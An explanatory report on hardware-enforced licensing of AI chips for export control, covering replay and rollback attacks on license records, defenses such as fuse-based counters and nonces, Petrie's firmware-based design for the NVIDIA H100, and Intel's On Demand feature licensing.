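# Hardware-Enforced Licensing of AI Chips and Its Resistance to Replay and Rollback

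## What a hardware license is and how old licenses or old memory can defeat it

Hardware-enforced licensing is a proposed way to control who can use advanced AI chips, the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Each chip needs a license, a signed digital message that lets that particular chip do a stated amount of work or run for a stated time. Once the chip has used up this allowance, it stops or slows down until its owner obtains another license. The issuer could be the manufacturer, a government regulator, or several parties who must all agree. Most proposals concern offline licensing, in which the chip checks licenses itself and needs no permanent network connection. These licenses are separate from export licenses, which governments grant to companies that want to sell chips abroad, although an issuer could tie one to the other.

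Interest in hardware licenses comes mainly from the difficulty of enforcing export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Enforcement relies on exporters checking their buyers against a list of barred organizations. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how easily smugglers get around that check. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one case a smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and later shipped them to China. At the time, neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to find out who held a chip after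 export.

A chip with a hardware license stops working unless it receives a new license, so an issuer who learns that chips have gone missing can shut them down without finding or contacting them. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes revocation as simply not issuing the next license. A remote shut-off command, by contrast, works only if it reaches the chip, and a smuggler can keep the chip running by keeping it off the internet or blocking the command.

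Offline licensing cannot disable a chip immediately, because a license already on the chip stays valid until the chip has used it up. CNAS's working paper states that offline licensing implies no power to shut chips down at will, a power the paper treats as undesirable. The size of the license therefore affects how long a stolen chip stays useful. If each license covers thirty days of work, a thief who takes a chip just after renewal gets thirty days of use, plus any unused licenses the owner had saved for that chip. Smaller licenses shorten this period but require honest owners to renew more often. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the right size among the open research questions.

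### Two reports from January 2024

In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its controls and asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions. In January 2024 two American research organizations published proposals ten days apart.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, outlines a hardened security module for every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware (the low-level software that starts and manages it) and, where the rules require a license, an up-to-date one for that specific chip. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The authors compare the periodically renewed license key to the licenses that unlock proprietary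 software, and note that hardware licenses of this kind already have some commercial uses. They would introduce the scheme in stages, starting with firmware updates that could bring an early version to exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show indelible traces of tampering, and still later ones would resist it well enough to make inspections less necessary. The authors estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware adequately.

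*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND Corporation paper by Kulp, Gonzales and five colleagues, discusses two mechanisms for limiting the uses of US-designed chips. One is offline licensing, which it divides into a license, a meter and a throttling action. The meter could measure use by counting elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to memory. Modern AI chips already track many of these quantities for other purposes. When the license's allowance runs out, throttling might disable one capability, such as memory transfers, make the chip run at a reduced level, or stop it altogether.

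Attackers can target any of these parts. An owner who makes the meter undercount or disables the throttle doesn't need to reuse a license. The parts also need more development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by technical feasibility and places on-chip metering and hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature.

How strong the protection must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish three settings, which O'Gara and colleagues also use. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery, as a cloud company with a reputation to lose would be. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and don't care about discovery, as might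 be true of a government that already holds smuggled chips. Ordinary commercial security features become inadequate well before the openly adversarial setting, because their designers did not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker with the hardware in hand. Much of chip security is also designed to protect the user from outsiders, whereas the likely attacker of a license check is the user.

Inspections help if attackers fear discovery, since a broken seal or a missing chip reveals tampering. Reusing old data may leave no such evidence, because the chip itself wrote every record in its memory. It may also be cheap to repeat. Petrie argues that designers should worry most about attacks that an owner can apply at low cost to thousands of chips, and copying data comes much closer to that than delicate work on the silicon.

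### The parts of a license check

The issuer of a license adds a digital signature computed with a secret private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the license or writes a new one without the private key, the signature fails the check. The chip must keep the public key where the chip's owner cannot replace it. Otherwise, the owner could substitute their own key and issue licenses. Each license also includes a device ID, a number unique to one chip, which identifies the chip that may use it.

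The chip needs non-volatile memory to keep a record while the power is off. The most common kind is flash, and an owner can usually rewrite standard flash from outside without much trouble. A fuse or antifuse stores one bit that a device can write once and nobody can erase, so a row of fuses can hold a number that can only increase.

Secure boot is a start-up check that refuses firmware without the manufacturer's valid signature. Without this check, an owner could install firmware that ignores licenses. Attestation is a device's report about its own identity, firmware or state, signed with the device's own private key. The manufacturer keeps a register of the matching public keys, so a remote regulator can tell which chip produced the report.

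### Four attacks that need no forgery

An owner can defeat a scheme made of these parts without forging a signature. A valid signature shows who produced a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the message is the latest or whether the chip has already acted on it. Security engineers call the missing property freshness. A message or stored record is fresh if it is current and not a copy of an old one.

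One of the four attacks uses a single license to unlock thousands of chips at once, and it has little to do with freshness. It can work if licenses do not state a device ID or if owners can easily change a chip's ID. To prevent it, each chip needs an ID that the owner can read to request licenses but that is very hard to modify. The issuer writes this ID into the license, and every other chip rejects that license.

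A fixed ID does not prevent replay, which is the reuse of a genuine message that has already served its purpose. Here, the owner presents an old license to the chip it names. O'Gara and colleagues describe the usual fix. The issuer numbers each owner's licenses in increasing order, and the chip stores the number of the last license it used and rejects any older ones.

The chip now depends on a stored number, which the owner may be able to change. Restoring old memory is a form of rollback, the return of a device's stored data or firmware to an earlier version that was once valid. After the restoration, the chip has no record of having used the license, so it checks the license against an outdated number and can accept it again.

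An owner can also defeat a license check by installing older firmware. If the manufacturer added the check in an update, earlier versions lack it but still carry the manufacturer's valid signature, so secure boot accepts them. A version with a flawed check that owners can bypass is nearly as useful to them. Manufacturers prevent this with a version ratchet, which stores the oldest firmware version the device will accept. The ratchet is a monotonic counter, a number that can rise but never fall, even if the device loses power. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* from the IETF, the body that writes technical standards for the internet, requires a rising sequence number in the description of each update for the same reason.

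A ratchet blocks only firmware versions below its current value. As Petrie points out, one flawed release stays usable indefinitely on every chip whose ratchet has not moved past it. A regulator would therefore want attestation of the ratchet's value, since a chip running the newest firmware can still accept an older version later. Old firmware also undoes the defenses against the other attacks, because device IDs and license numbers protect nothing without the program that compares them.

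### Using license 7 twice

Cryptography alone does not stop an owner from restoring old memory. For example, a chip accepts numbered licenses, each good for thirty days of work, and records the numbers it has used in ordinary flash memory. It has used licenses 1 to 6. The owner obtains license 7 and copies the flash before using the license. The chip accepts license 7, adds it to the list, works for thirty days and stops. The owner then restores the copy, which lists only licenses 1 to 6, so the chip accepts license 7 again.

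| Moment | List in flash | Signature on the list | Chip's response to license 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 1 to 6 | valid | accepts |
| After thirty days of work | 1 to 7 | valid | rejects |
| After the owner restores the copy | 1 to 6 | valid | accepts |

The last row is the same as the first, and the owner can return to that state any number of times. Using license 7 twelve times would give 360 days of work.

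The signature column covers a design in which the chip signs the list with its own private key. This stops an owner who tries to delete the 7 directly, because the edited list no longer matches its signature. But the owner in the example restores the old list, 1 to 6, without editing it. The chip itself signed exactly those numbers, so the signature will pass the check for as long as the chip keeps its key. Petrie makes the same point about signed license records, which prevent trivial modifications but remain vulnerable to someone who reloads a past state.

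Encryption fails in the same way. The owner can copy the encrypted list without being able to read it, and if they restore that copy later, it decrypts correctly into the old numbers.

Adding more information to the record does not by itself stop the owner from restoring an old list. A device ID would prevent the owner from using another chip's list, but the old list comes from the same chip. A date would help only if the chip could reliably tell today's date. A version number would help only if the chip had a separate indication of the latest version, and if that indication is also stored in flash, the owner can restore both together.

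Hiding the record does not solve the problem either. XCP, a copy-protection system on music CDs, kept the number of copies a customer could still make in a hidden file on the customer's computer. The Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker found that hiding this file was the only real protection. Anyone who got past that could restore the original count, because XCP had no other record to compare with the file.

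Researchers in digital rights management (DRM), which controls how customers use the music, films and software they buy, knew of this problem by 2001. In *How to Manage Persistent State in DRM Systems*, Shapiro and Vingralek (2001) considered machines wholly under the user's control. They proposed either keeping the records with an outside service or relying on a small amount of secure memory and one-way counters in the machine. AI chip designers face much the same choice.

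### What the owner cannot repeat

The chip's decision about a license is a function f(L, M, K) of the license (L), the contents of the chip's rewritable memory (M), and whatever is inside the chip that the owner cannot reach, such as its keys and device ID (K). The owner can present the same L again and restore the same M. If K never changes, the check receives the same inputs and must produce the same answer, however elaborate the cryptography in f. To produce a different answer, the check needs an input that the owner cannot return to its earlier value.

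That input can be a monotonic counter inside the chip, which nobody can reverse. The counter stores the number of the last license used, and the chip accepts only licenses with a higher number. The counter reads 6 before the chip uses license 7 and 7 afterward. Restoring the flash does not change the counter, so the chip rejects license 7 the second time and no longer needs the list in flash. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could build such a counter by burning one fuse per license, which suits a count that rises rarely and stays small. The meter's running total needs the same protection if it must survive a restart, but it is harder to protect because a count of arithmetic operations rises far too fast for fuses, and frequent saving would wear out flash.

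A persistent clock can also supply the irreversible input, since its reading survives a loss of power and the owner cannot set it back. If license 7 carries an expiry date, the chip will reject it after that date whatever its memory contains. An expiry date also limits stockpiling, whereas a counter accepts any number of saved licenses as long as the owner uses them in order. But if a license grants an amount of work and has only an expiry date to protect it, an owner who can restore the memory can reuse it until that date. A designer worried about both stockpiling and reuse would want a clock and a counter.

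The chip can instead send the issuer a new challenge. It generates a nonce, a value that it uses only once, and includes it in a request for permission to run. The issuer signs a reply that contains the same nonce. The chip accepts only a reply to its latest request, so an old reply fails the check because its nonce doesn't match. Petrie proposes this as the fallback for chips that have no secure non-volatile memory to spare, with a new request each time the chip starts up. The issuer then keeps the record of what the chip has received, so the owner cannot restore an earlier copy.

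This arrangement still counts as offline licensing, because the owner can carry the request to the issuer and bring back the reply. But it is more work for both of them, because a chip that relies on nonces needs a new reply after every restart. If the issuer is slow or unavailable, a data center can sit idle. A chip with a counter, by contrast, can accept licenses in advance and restart as often as its owner likes.

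The nonce also has to be new every time, and the chip has to store it securely until the reply arrives. If the owner could make the chip generate the same nonce again, or could reload the pending nonce into its memory, the chip would accept the old reply again. Losing the pending nonce in a power failure does not create this weakness, because the chip then has no request pending and must generate a new nonce.

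Attestation reports must also be fresh. A truthful report from last year still carries a valid signature today, even if the chip's firmware has since changed. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives three ways to establish that a report is current: synchronized clocks, nonces, and epoch IDs, which are values that a trusted source periodically sends to all the parties. *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) reports that nonces are the common choice in current practice. In attestation, the regulator relying on the report supplies the nonce and the chip signs it, whereas in licensing the chip generates the nonce and the license issuer signs it.

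## A license check added by firmware to existing AI chips

In 2024 Petrie looked for the simplest form of hardware licensing that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, and that the update could reach new chips and those already sold within a year. Hardware with stronger protection could follow in two to four years and use the same license files, so regulators would not have to change how they approve licenses. Other proposals for hardware licensing often assume new chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, makes offline licensing depend on manufacturers building the capability into future hardware, probably under a legal or treaty mandate.

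These estimates assume that the chip already has secure boot, a version ratchet and some non-volatile memory that its owner cannot easily rewrite. Petrie expects the license check to be simpler than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021. Those restrictions had to distinguish one kind of workload from another, while a license check only has to determine whether the chip may run.

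### From license to working chip

A license in this design is a small signed file containing a device ID, a license ID and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example license grants 10^15 cycles. He prefers cycles to a count of arithmetic operations because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. A chip also probably has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. The comparison is useful only if the firmware penalizes a mismatch, for example by discarding the rest of the allowance.

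The regulator signs each license with a private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it from changes. If someone steals the regulator's private key, the manufacturer can replace the public key with an update, but a chip whose owner declines the update will keep accepting licenses signed with the stolen key. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each license, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. The manufacturer's signing key needs the same care, because anyone who has it can sign firmware that has no license check.

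Once secure boot has accepted the firmware, the firmware looks for a stored license and makes four checks:

1. The device ID in the license matches the chip's own.
2. The license ID is higher than the ID of any license the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number, which rules out a negative one.
4. The signature is valid for this exact file under the regulator's key.

If no stored license passes, the chip does not compute and reports that it needs a license. If a license passes, the firmware records its ID, adds its allowance to a meter and lets the chip compute. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license. Petrie would let owners store several licenses on the chip so that it can go from one to the next without interruption.

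The firmware records the ID before it credits the allowance because the owner controls the power supply and could cut it between the two steps. If the power fails at that point, the chip has marked the license as used without crediting the allowance, so the owner has to ask for another license but gains no extra computation. In the opposite order, the chip could start working under a license it has not yet marked as used, and a power cut at that moment would let the owner use the license again.

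The owner would gain little from this if the record followed within microseconds, since a power cut also clears Petrie's meter, but a lot if something delayed or prevented the record. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, notes that writing to an antifuse depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker may be able to disable. A careful design would therefore write the record, read it back to confirm the write, and only then credit the allowance.

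The meter's reading is erased when the chip loses power, so the owner loses whatever was left of the current license. Keeping the balance would require memory that the firmware can rewrite and the owner cannot. This rules out fuses, which cannot be rewritten, and ordinary flash, which the owner can rewrite. O'Gara and colleagues describe a compromise in which a chip copies its counter to flash once an hour and a capacitor supplies enough power for a last copy when the power fails. A firmware update cannot add a capacitor to a chip that lacks one, and the flash would still need protection from the owner.

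Losing the balance matters little for a chip that runs for weeks without a break, but it could be a serious problem in a cloud data center. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a confidential computing mode that hides a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. In a technical post on this mode, NVIDIA explains that the host resets the chip when a customer's session ends, which wipes its memory and returns it to the start of its boot sequence. If the licensing firmware treated every such reset as a new start, each change of customer would use up a license. To avoid this, the manufacturer would have to store the meter where the reset does not wipe it.

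### Recording used licenses

Petrie considers three defenses against license reuse. The simplest is to record the used license IDs in flash memory. As the example of license 7 showed, an owner who can write to the flash can restore an earlier copy of this record, even if the chip has signed it.

A safer option is to store the last license's number in fuses, which also hold the version ratchet. Petrie points out that the design already depends on the ratchet, since an owner who could reverse it could load old firmware with no license check. Storing the license number the same way therefore adds little new risk. The drawback is limited space, as he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits.

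A fuse can change only once, so every increase in the stored number burns at least one more fuse, and 100 fuses allow at most 100 increases, however the number is encoded. If the design uses fuses, the regulator therefore has to number each chip's licenses in a separate sequence with no gaps. O'Gara and colleagues instead describe IDs that count up across all the licenses issued to one operator. If an operator had 1,000 chips and renewed them in turn, a chip's second license could be number 1,001, which is too high for 100 fuses to record at one fuse per number.

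For chips with no spare secure memory, Petrie proposes nonces as a fallback, with the chip sending a new request for permission each time it starts. The regulator could immediately sign requests from chips it has approved in advance. But after a power failure, a data center with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 signed replies before all of them could work again.

### How long the fuses last

The number of spare fuses limits how many licenses a chip can use in its lifetime. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles per second, the example license lasts

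10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

A chip with 100 spare fuses could therefore run for about 681 days, and one with ten could run for 68 days. These figures assume a speed of 1.7 GHz, which is near the top of the H100's range. NVIDIA (2024) lists a base speed of 1.08 GHz and a boost speed of 1.785 GHz for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip. At the base speed the same license would last 10.7 days, so an allowance in cycles only roughly determines how long a chip can run.

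O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for about three years. The table compares three license sizes over that period for a chip that runs continuously at 1.7 GHz and never restarts. The last column is for an owner who has no unused licenses.

| Length of license | Clock cycles | Fuses needed for three years | How long 100 fuses last | Longest run after the regulator stops issuing licenses |
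|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 × 10^14 | 1,095 | 100 days | 1 day |
| 6.8 days (Petrie's example) | 10^15 | 161 | 1.9 years | 6.8 days |
| 30 days | 4.4 × 10^15 | 37 | 8.2 years | 30 days |

Daily licenses would let a regulator withdraw permission quickly, but they need far more fuses than Petrie (2025) expects an existing chip to have. He calculates that five years of daily licenses would take about 2,000 antifuse bits, which designers of a new chip could set aside. For existing chips, he recommends larger licenses. Monthly licenses would fit within 100 fuses, but an owner could keep using the chip for up to 30 days after the regulator decided to stop them.

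This delay matters little if the license is meant to deter smuggling, because a smuggler would get only 30 days of use from a chip that could have worked for three years. It matters more if a regulator wants to halt the training of a dangerous model, because 30 days may be long enough for the owner to finish it. The allowance is a number in the file, so the regulator could vary it and give shorter licenses to chips in places where theft or smuggling is more likely, though those chips would run out of fuses sooner.

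Restarts shorten all of these lifetimes. A chip uses a new license each time it starts and each time its allowance runs out. With monthly licenses, three years of continuous work uses 37 of the 100 fuses and leaves 63 for restarts, or about 21 a year. If the owner restarts the chip every week, it burns 52 fuses a year and reaches its limit in less than two years, even with monthly licenses. Larger licenses help only if the chip runs for long periods between restarts.

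Once the chip has blown its last fuse, it can no longer record a new license and has to either stop working permanently or request permission at each start. The manufacturer would have to choose between these options in advance. If the firmware instead accepted licenses without recording them, an owner could reuse the final license indefinitely.

### Licenses saved for later

Petrie's licenses have no expiry date, so an owner who expects a cutoff could stockpile them. Twenty unused licenses like the one in the example, each with its own ID, would allow another 136 days of work after the regulator stopped issuing new ones.

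As a remedy, Petrie proposes that the regulator require proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before sending it more. The chip would put the ID of its last used license in an attestation report and sign the report with its private key. The regulator could compare this ID with the last one issued and refuse to send another license if the chip had too many unused. If each license lasted 6.8 days, a limit of two unused licenses, plus the one in progress, would give the owner at most about 20 days of work after a cutoff.

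As long as the license number is stored in fuses, where it can only rise, the owner would gain nothing by sending an old report. An old report would show fewer licenses used than the chip has actually used, so the regulator would have less reason to send another. If the number were stored in flash, the owner could let the chip use a license, obtain a truthful report, restore the flash to its earlier state and use the same license again. The regulator would see steady use and keep sending licenses, which the owner could save for later.

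O'Gara and colleagues suggest that expiry dates would also limit stockpiling, but these require a persistent clock, which firmware cannot add to a chip that lacks one. Making the chip request permission each time it starts prevents stockpiling and does not require a clock.

### What NVIDIA has disclosed about the H100

Petrie's claim that existing chips could support licensing rests mainly on NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which states that a component called the CEC checks the chip's firmware before allowing it to start. The CEC also provides rollback protection, revocation of old signing keys and remote attestation. Petrie reasoned that rollback protection requires secure non-volatile memory to hold the oldest permitted version, and concluded that the H100 must have the features he considers essential.

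The brief does not give the size of this memory or how much of it is free, so nobody outside NVIDIA can work out the H100's fuse budget from it. Petrie acknowledges this gap. It is also unclear whether the firmware that would run the license check can write to the memory. NVIDIA says the CEC authenticates the GPU's firmware and has its own addresses on one of the board's communication lines, which suggests that it is separate from the main chip. If the spare memory is in the CEC, the license check would have to reach it through connections on the board. The owner might be able to interfere with those connections unless the two components authenticated their messages.

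According to its post on confidential computing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100 to identify the chip, and keeps the matching public key. The chip can sign a report on its firmware and configuration, which is most of what a regulator would need for attested proof of use. NVIDIA would still have to add the license number to the report and, as Petrie notes, the value of the version ratchet if the report does not already contain it. NVIDIA can therefore write fuses on the H100 in the factory, but this does not show that firmware could burn more of them in a customer's data center.

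The confidential computing mode itself would be a poor basis for licensing. NVIDIA says the mode helps prevent replay and software rollback, but its purpose is to protect a customer's work, and the machine's operator can turn it off with a command. NVIDIA also disables the chip's performance counters in this mode because they could leak information about that work, so a license meter would need a counter that keeps running. The performance counters are a weak choice even outside this mode. O'Gara and colleagues note that users can reset them, and Ansari considers them the least secure of three proposed ways to meter AI chips because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

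NVIDIA already ships firmware updates that restrict downgrades. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for users of its security features on one family of H100-generation systems, the company does not support returning to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier after updating to 1.8.0. It is unclear from the wording whether the hardware would reject the older version.

### One flaw in every chip

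Three months after the CNAS and RAND reports, the security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) published a critique of the kind of mechanism they proposed. He imagined every chip containing the same memory-safety flaw, a programming error that can let an attacker run their own code. Finding the flaw might take a lot of work, but bypassing the license check on each additional chip would then cost very little. Rohlf argued that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. It might do so if attackers needed custom equipment to extract a different secret from every chip.

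Rohlf expected a government to extract the firmware and search it for errors, and also to target the source code and the engineers who wrote it. In Petrie's design, an obvious target for such an attacker is the code that reads the license file. The firmware has to read this file, which the owner supplies, before it can check the signature, so an error in that code could let a malformed file take control of the chip. A short file with a fixed format would reduce the risk, because the firmware would need very little code to read it.

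Petrie's paper, published later the same month, does not mention Rohlf, but his concern with attacks that scale cheaply amounts to much the same standard. He expects physical attacks to be harder to spread because they may require expensive equipment and delicate work on each chip. That is reasonable for physical tampering, but attacks that exploit a firmware flaw do spread cheaply. He would guard against such flaws with thorough testing before release, outside audits, and rewards for researchers who report problems. When someone found a flaw, the manufacturer would fix it and have owners raise the ratchet so that the faulty version could no longer run.

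Repairs work well for owners who want to keep receiving licenses, because a regulator can refuse the next license until attestation shows that the chip has the new firmware and can no longer return to the old version. Smugglers don't receive licenses, so they have no reason to install the repair. Their chips will stop when the last license runs out, but the faulty firmware will remain. If somebody finds a way around the check two years later, the smugglers can use the chips again. Rohlf similarly warned that patching would be difficult once the devices were in an adversary's hands.

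The update also has to be installed on the chip. Rohlf argued that the mechanism offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because buyers will look for chips without it. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the update, or make it a condition of buying more chips on favorable export terms. The manufacturer could also make it a condition of the warranty. None of these would persuade someone who already has smuggled chips and does not expect to deal with the manufacturer again.

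A firmware check would therefore be most useful against companies that have something to lose and people who steal chips after the update. It would be much weaker against a government with its own security researchers. Petrie claims only that the design could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive, not that it is fully secure. In 2025 he wrote that firmware-based licensing could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure, and proposed building thousands of separate checks into future chips.

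### The missing prototype

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months, but none has been published yet. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licensing for AI as nascent. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari was more optimistic about attestation for licensing if it builds on security features that manufacturers already sell, and expected this to need engineering work but no fundamental research.

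The closest experiment concerns what a chip might do when it has no license. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) simulated an NVIDIA A100, the chip before the H100, and restricted parts of its memory system while it ran typical AI calculations. Cutting one of these resources to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Shrinking the cache, the fast memory near the processor, greatly slowed the stage in which a language model reads a prompt but barely affected the stage in which it writes an answer. Slowing access to the cache had the opposite pattern. To slow both stages, a regulator would have to combine several restrictions.

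This throttling needs new circuits, so a manufacturer could not add it to existing chips with firmware. The experiment did not include a license check. The researchers list firmware-based licensing among earlier proposals.

Secure boot makes it hard for outside researchers to test Petrie's design on a real H100, because the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. They could instead build the license checks on another device and cut the power at different moments to see whether a used license ever becomes valid again. Only NVIDIA can readily find out how many unused fuses an H100 has and whether its firmware can burn them.

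## Intel On Demand: licensed processor features in a commercial product

Intel has sold server processors with a working license check, although the licenses unlock optional features, not the whole chip. Intel first called the system Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. The company launched it with the fourth generation of Xeon, its line of data center processors, and continued it into the fifth. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) reports that Intel had already tried the idea with some customers on the two generations before the fourth.

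Most of the licensed features were accelerators, circuits that take over particular jobs such as compressing data or balancing network traffic. The processors shipped with these circuits built in, but customers had to pay to use them. Intel's product page describes two ways to pay. Under the activation model, a customer bought a one-time license, either with the processor or later. Under the consumption model, which Intel offered through companies such as HPE, Lenovo and phoenixNAP, customers paid for use and, according to ServeTheHome, could turn features on and off as needed. The payment model matters for security because it determines what an owner could gain by restoring old memory.

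### Activating a feature

Every eligible processor has a device ID called the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN). Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes the activation steps. An administrator reads the PPIN of each processor in the server, downloads an activation key from Lenovo's website and uploads it to the server's management controller. The processor then checks the license itself, so this is a form of offline licensing.

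Intel engineer Box (2022) described the check's two stages in *Intel Software Defined Silicon* when he submitted the Linux driver. Software first writes an Authentication Key Certificate to non-volatile memory inside the processor. It then delivers a Capability Activation Payload, the license for a particular feature. The processor uses the stored certificate to verify the payload and, if it is genuine, updates its configuration. According to the Linux kernel documentation (2022), the feature becomes fully active only after a cold reboot, in which the server powers down completely and starts again.

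Linux only delivers the files to a mailbox, a small buffer that it shares with the licensing hardware. The processor would therefore still check the files if an owner modified the Linux driver.

Intel (2022) published the format of the license in a set of interface documents. Each license contains:

- a type, either one-time or metered
- a 64-bit license ID
- the PPIN of the processor it is for
- a revision number
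- codes for the features it unlocks

The PPIN lets a processor reject a license meant for another one.

The processor must also reject an Authentication Key Certificate that an owner has forged. Intel's documents do not identify the key that protects against this, but the processor counts failed attempts to authenticate a certificate, so it evidently checks the certificate before trusting it. This could let an issuer change its signing key by sending a new certificate, whereas Petrie's design needs a firmware update. The processor stores a revision number for the key, but Intel does not say whether it refuses older revisions. If it accepts them, a thief could keep using a stolen key after the issuer had replaced it.

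### Limits on attempts and memory writes

The processor counts failed certificates and failed licenses separately, and each count has a threshold that applies until the next power cycle. The processor also limits the total number of certificates and licenses that software can install between power cycles. Intel gives each limit three bits, so none can be higher than seven.

Intel does not say why it set the limits. Nobody could realistically guess a valid signature, even with unlimited attempts. The limits would be more useful against someone who submits many malformed files in search of a programming error, an attack that also threatens Petrie's design. They slow this search but do not prevent it, because restarting the server allows another round of attempts.

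They also reduce wear. The processor's license memory is rewritable but can be updated only a limited number of times, and warning flags appear at 50, 75 and 90 percent of that limit. Intel's documents do not give the limit or describe what happens when the memory reaches it. Petrie's fuses have the same problem.

The memory also holds a license count that, in Intel's words, "always goes up." Each license has a validity bit, which would allow the processor to cancel a license without lowering the count. Intel's Linux tool sets a maximum of 16 licenses, but an AI chip that needed a new license every 30 days would use 37 in three years. Intel therefore seems to have built On Demand for occasional upgrades, not regular renewal.

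### The meter

For metered licenses, the processor keeps a record called the meter certificate, which contains a counter for each feature and a master counter of the time the processor has been on. If a feature's counter rises by 300 hours while the master counter rises by 700, the customer has used the feature for 300 of the 700 hours that the processor was on.

The master counter has 32 bits and by default rises once a second. It can therefore run for

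2^32 seconds ≈ 4.29 billion seconds ≈ 136 years

before it returns to zero. This is important because a counter that starts again from zero within the processor's lifetime is no longer monotonic. The choice of unit makes the difference. With ticks of one millisecond, the counter would last only 50 days, and if it counted clock cycles at 1.7 GHz, as Petrie's meter might, it would last 2.5 seconds.

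The processor saves the meter periodically, and the version available for attestation changes only every eight hours (Box 2024, *Intel On Demand*). Box also proposed a way to read the current values, which the accompanying tool labels "live unattested meter data." A vendor can therefore have figures up to eight hours old with proof of their origin, or current figures without that proof.

Saving the count every eight hours means 1,095 updates a year, far more than a few hundred fuses could record. Intel's public documents do not cover what happens if the power fails between updates. If the processor loses the unsaved part of the count, the customer gets up to eight hours of free use. Because the meter counts up toward a bill, the customer would then have a reason to cut the power deliberately. In Petrie's design, an owner who cuts the power loses the rest of a prepaid allowance.

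### Proving that a certificate is current

A customer could try to lower a bill by sending the vendor an old meter certificate. The vendor could detect some attempts from the master counter, because a certificate with a lower value than the last one must be old. But if the customer sent the last certificate again, the value would be unchanged, as if the server had been off all month.

The certificate's published layout does not include a cryptographic signature either. Its "signature" field holds only the letters MTDB, which identify the type of data. Intel supplied a signature through SPDM, an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity and report its state. The processor can sign a hash of the memory that holds the meter certificate. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash.

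The vendor sends the processor a nonce. The processor hashes its current meter memory and signs a reply that covers the hash and the nonce. The vendor then hashes the certificate that the customer sent and compares the two hashes. They differ if the customer sent last month's certificate, and if the customer also sends last month's signed reply, the nonce is wrong. Intel's documents list the messages in this exchange but leave the details of the nonce to the SPDM standard.

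The protection depends on who chooses the nonce. In Intel's description, the requests come from the platform root of trust, a security component in the server. By choosing the nonce, this component can verify that the reply is new, but a remote vendor cannot be sure of this unless it supplies the nonce itself or trusts the component. The Linux software was also incomplete at first. Box (2024), in *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, proposed a driver that could carry any SPDM message, but the accompanying tool could request only the processor's identity certificates and their hashes, not a signed report on its licenses or meter.

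SPDM also cannot detect a rollback of the memory. If an owner restored the processor's meter memory to last month's contents, the processor would hash those contents and sign the hash with the new nonce. The vendor would receive a newly signed report that matches the memory but contains an old meter reading.

### What an owner could gain from old memory

An owner gains nothing from rolling back a one-time activation. Restoring the earlier memory, which does not contain the license, removes a feature the owner has paid for. Replaying the license on the same processor only reactivates the feature. Intel could therefore sell one-time activations without solving the problem of license 7.

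This changes if an activation can end. In its documents, Intel mentions that a license could "potentially migrate from one CPU to another" but does not explain how. An owner who moved a license to a second processor and then restored the first processor's memory to its earlier state would have the feature on both.

*Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott, Berent, et al., 2022), an Intel patent application, describes licenses that turn features off as well as on. An owner could deactivate a feature, stop paying for it, and then reuse the old activation license. To prevent this, the application proposes that the device increase a version number whenever it carries out a license and reject any license whose number is not higher than the device's. The device could also keep a list of the licenses it has used and report attempts to reuse them to the manufacturer.

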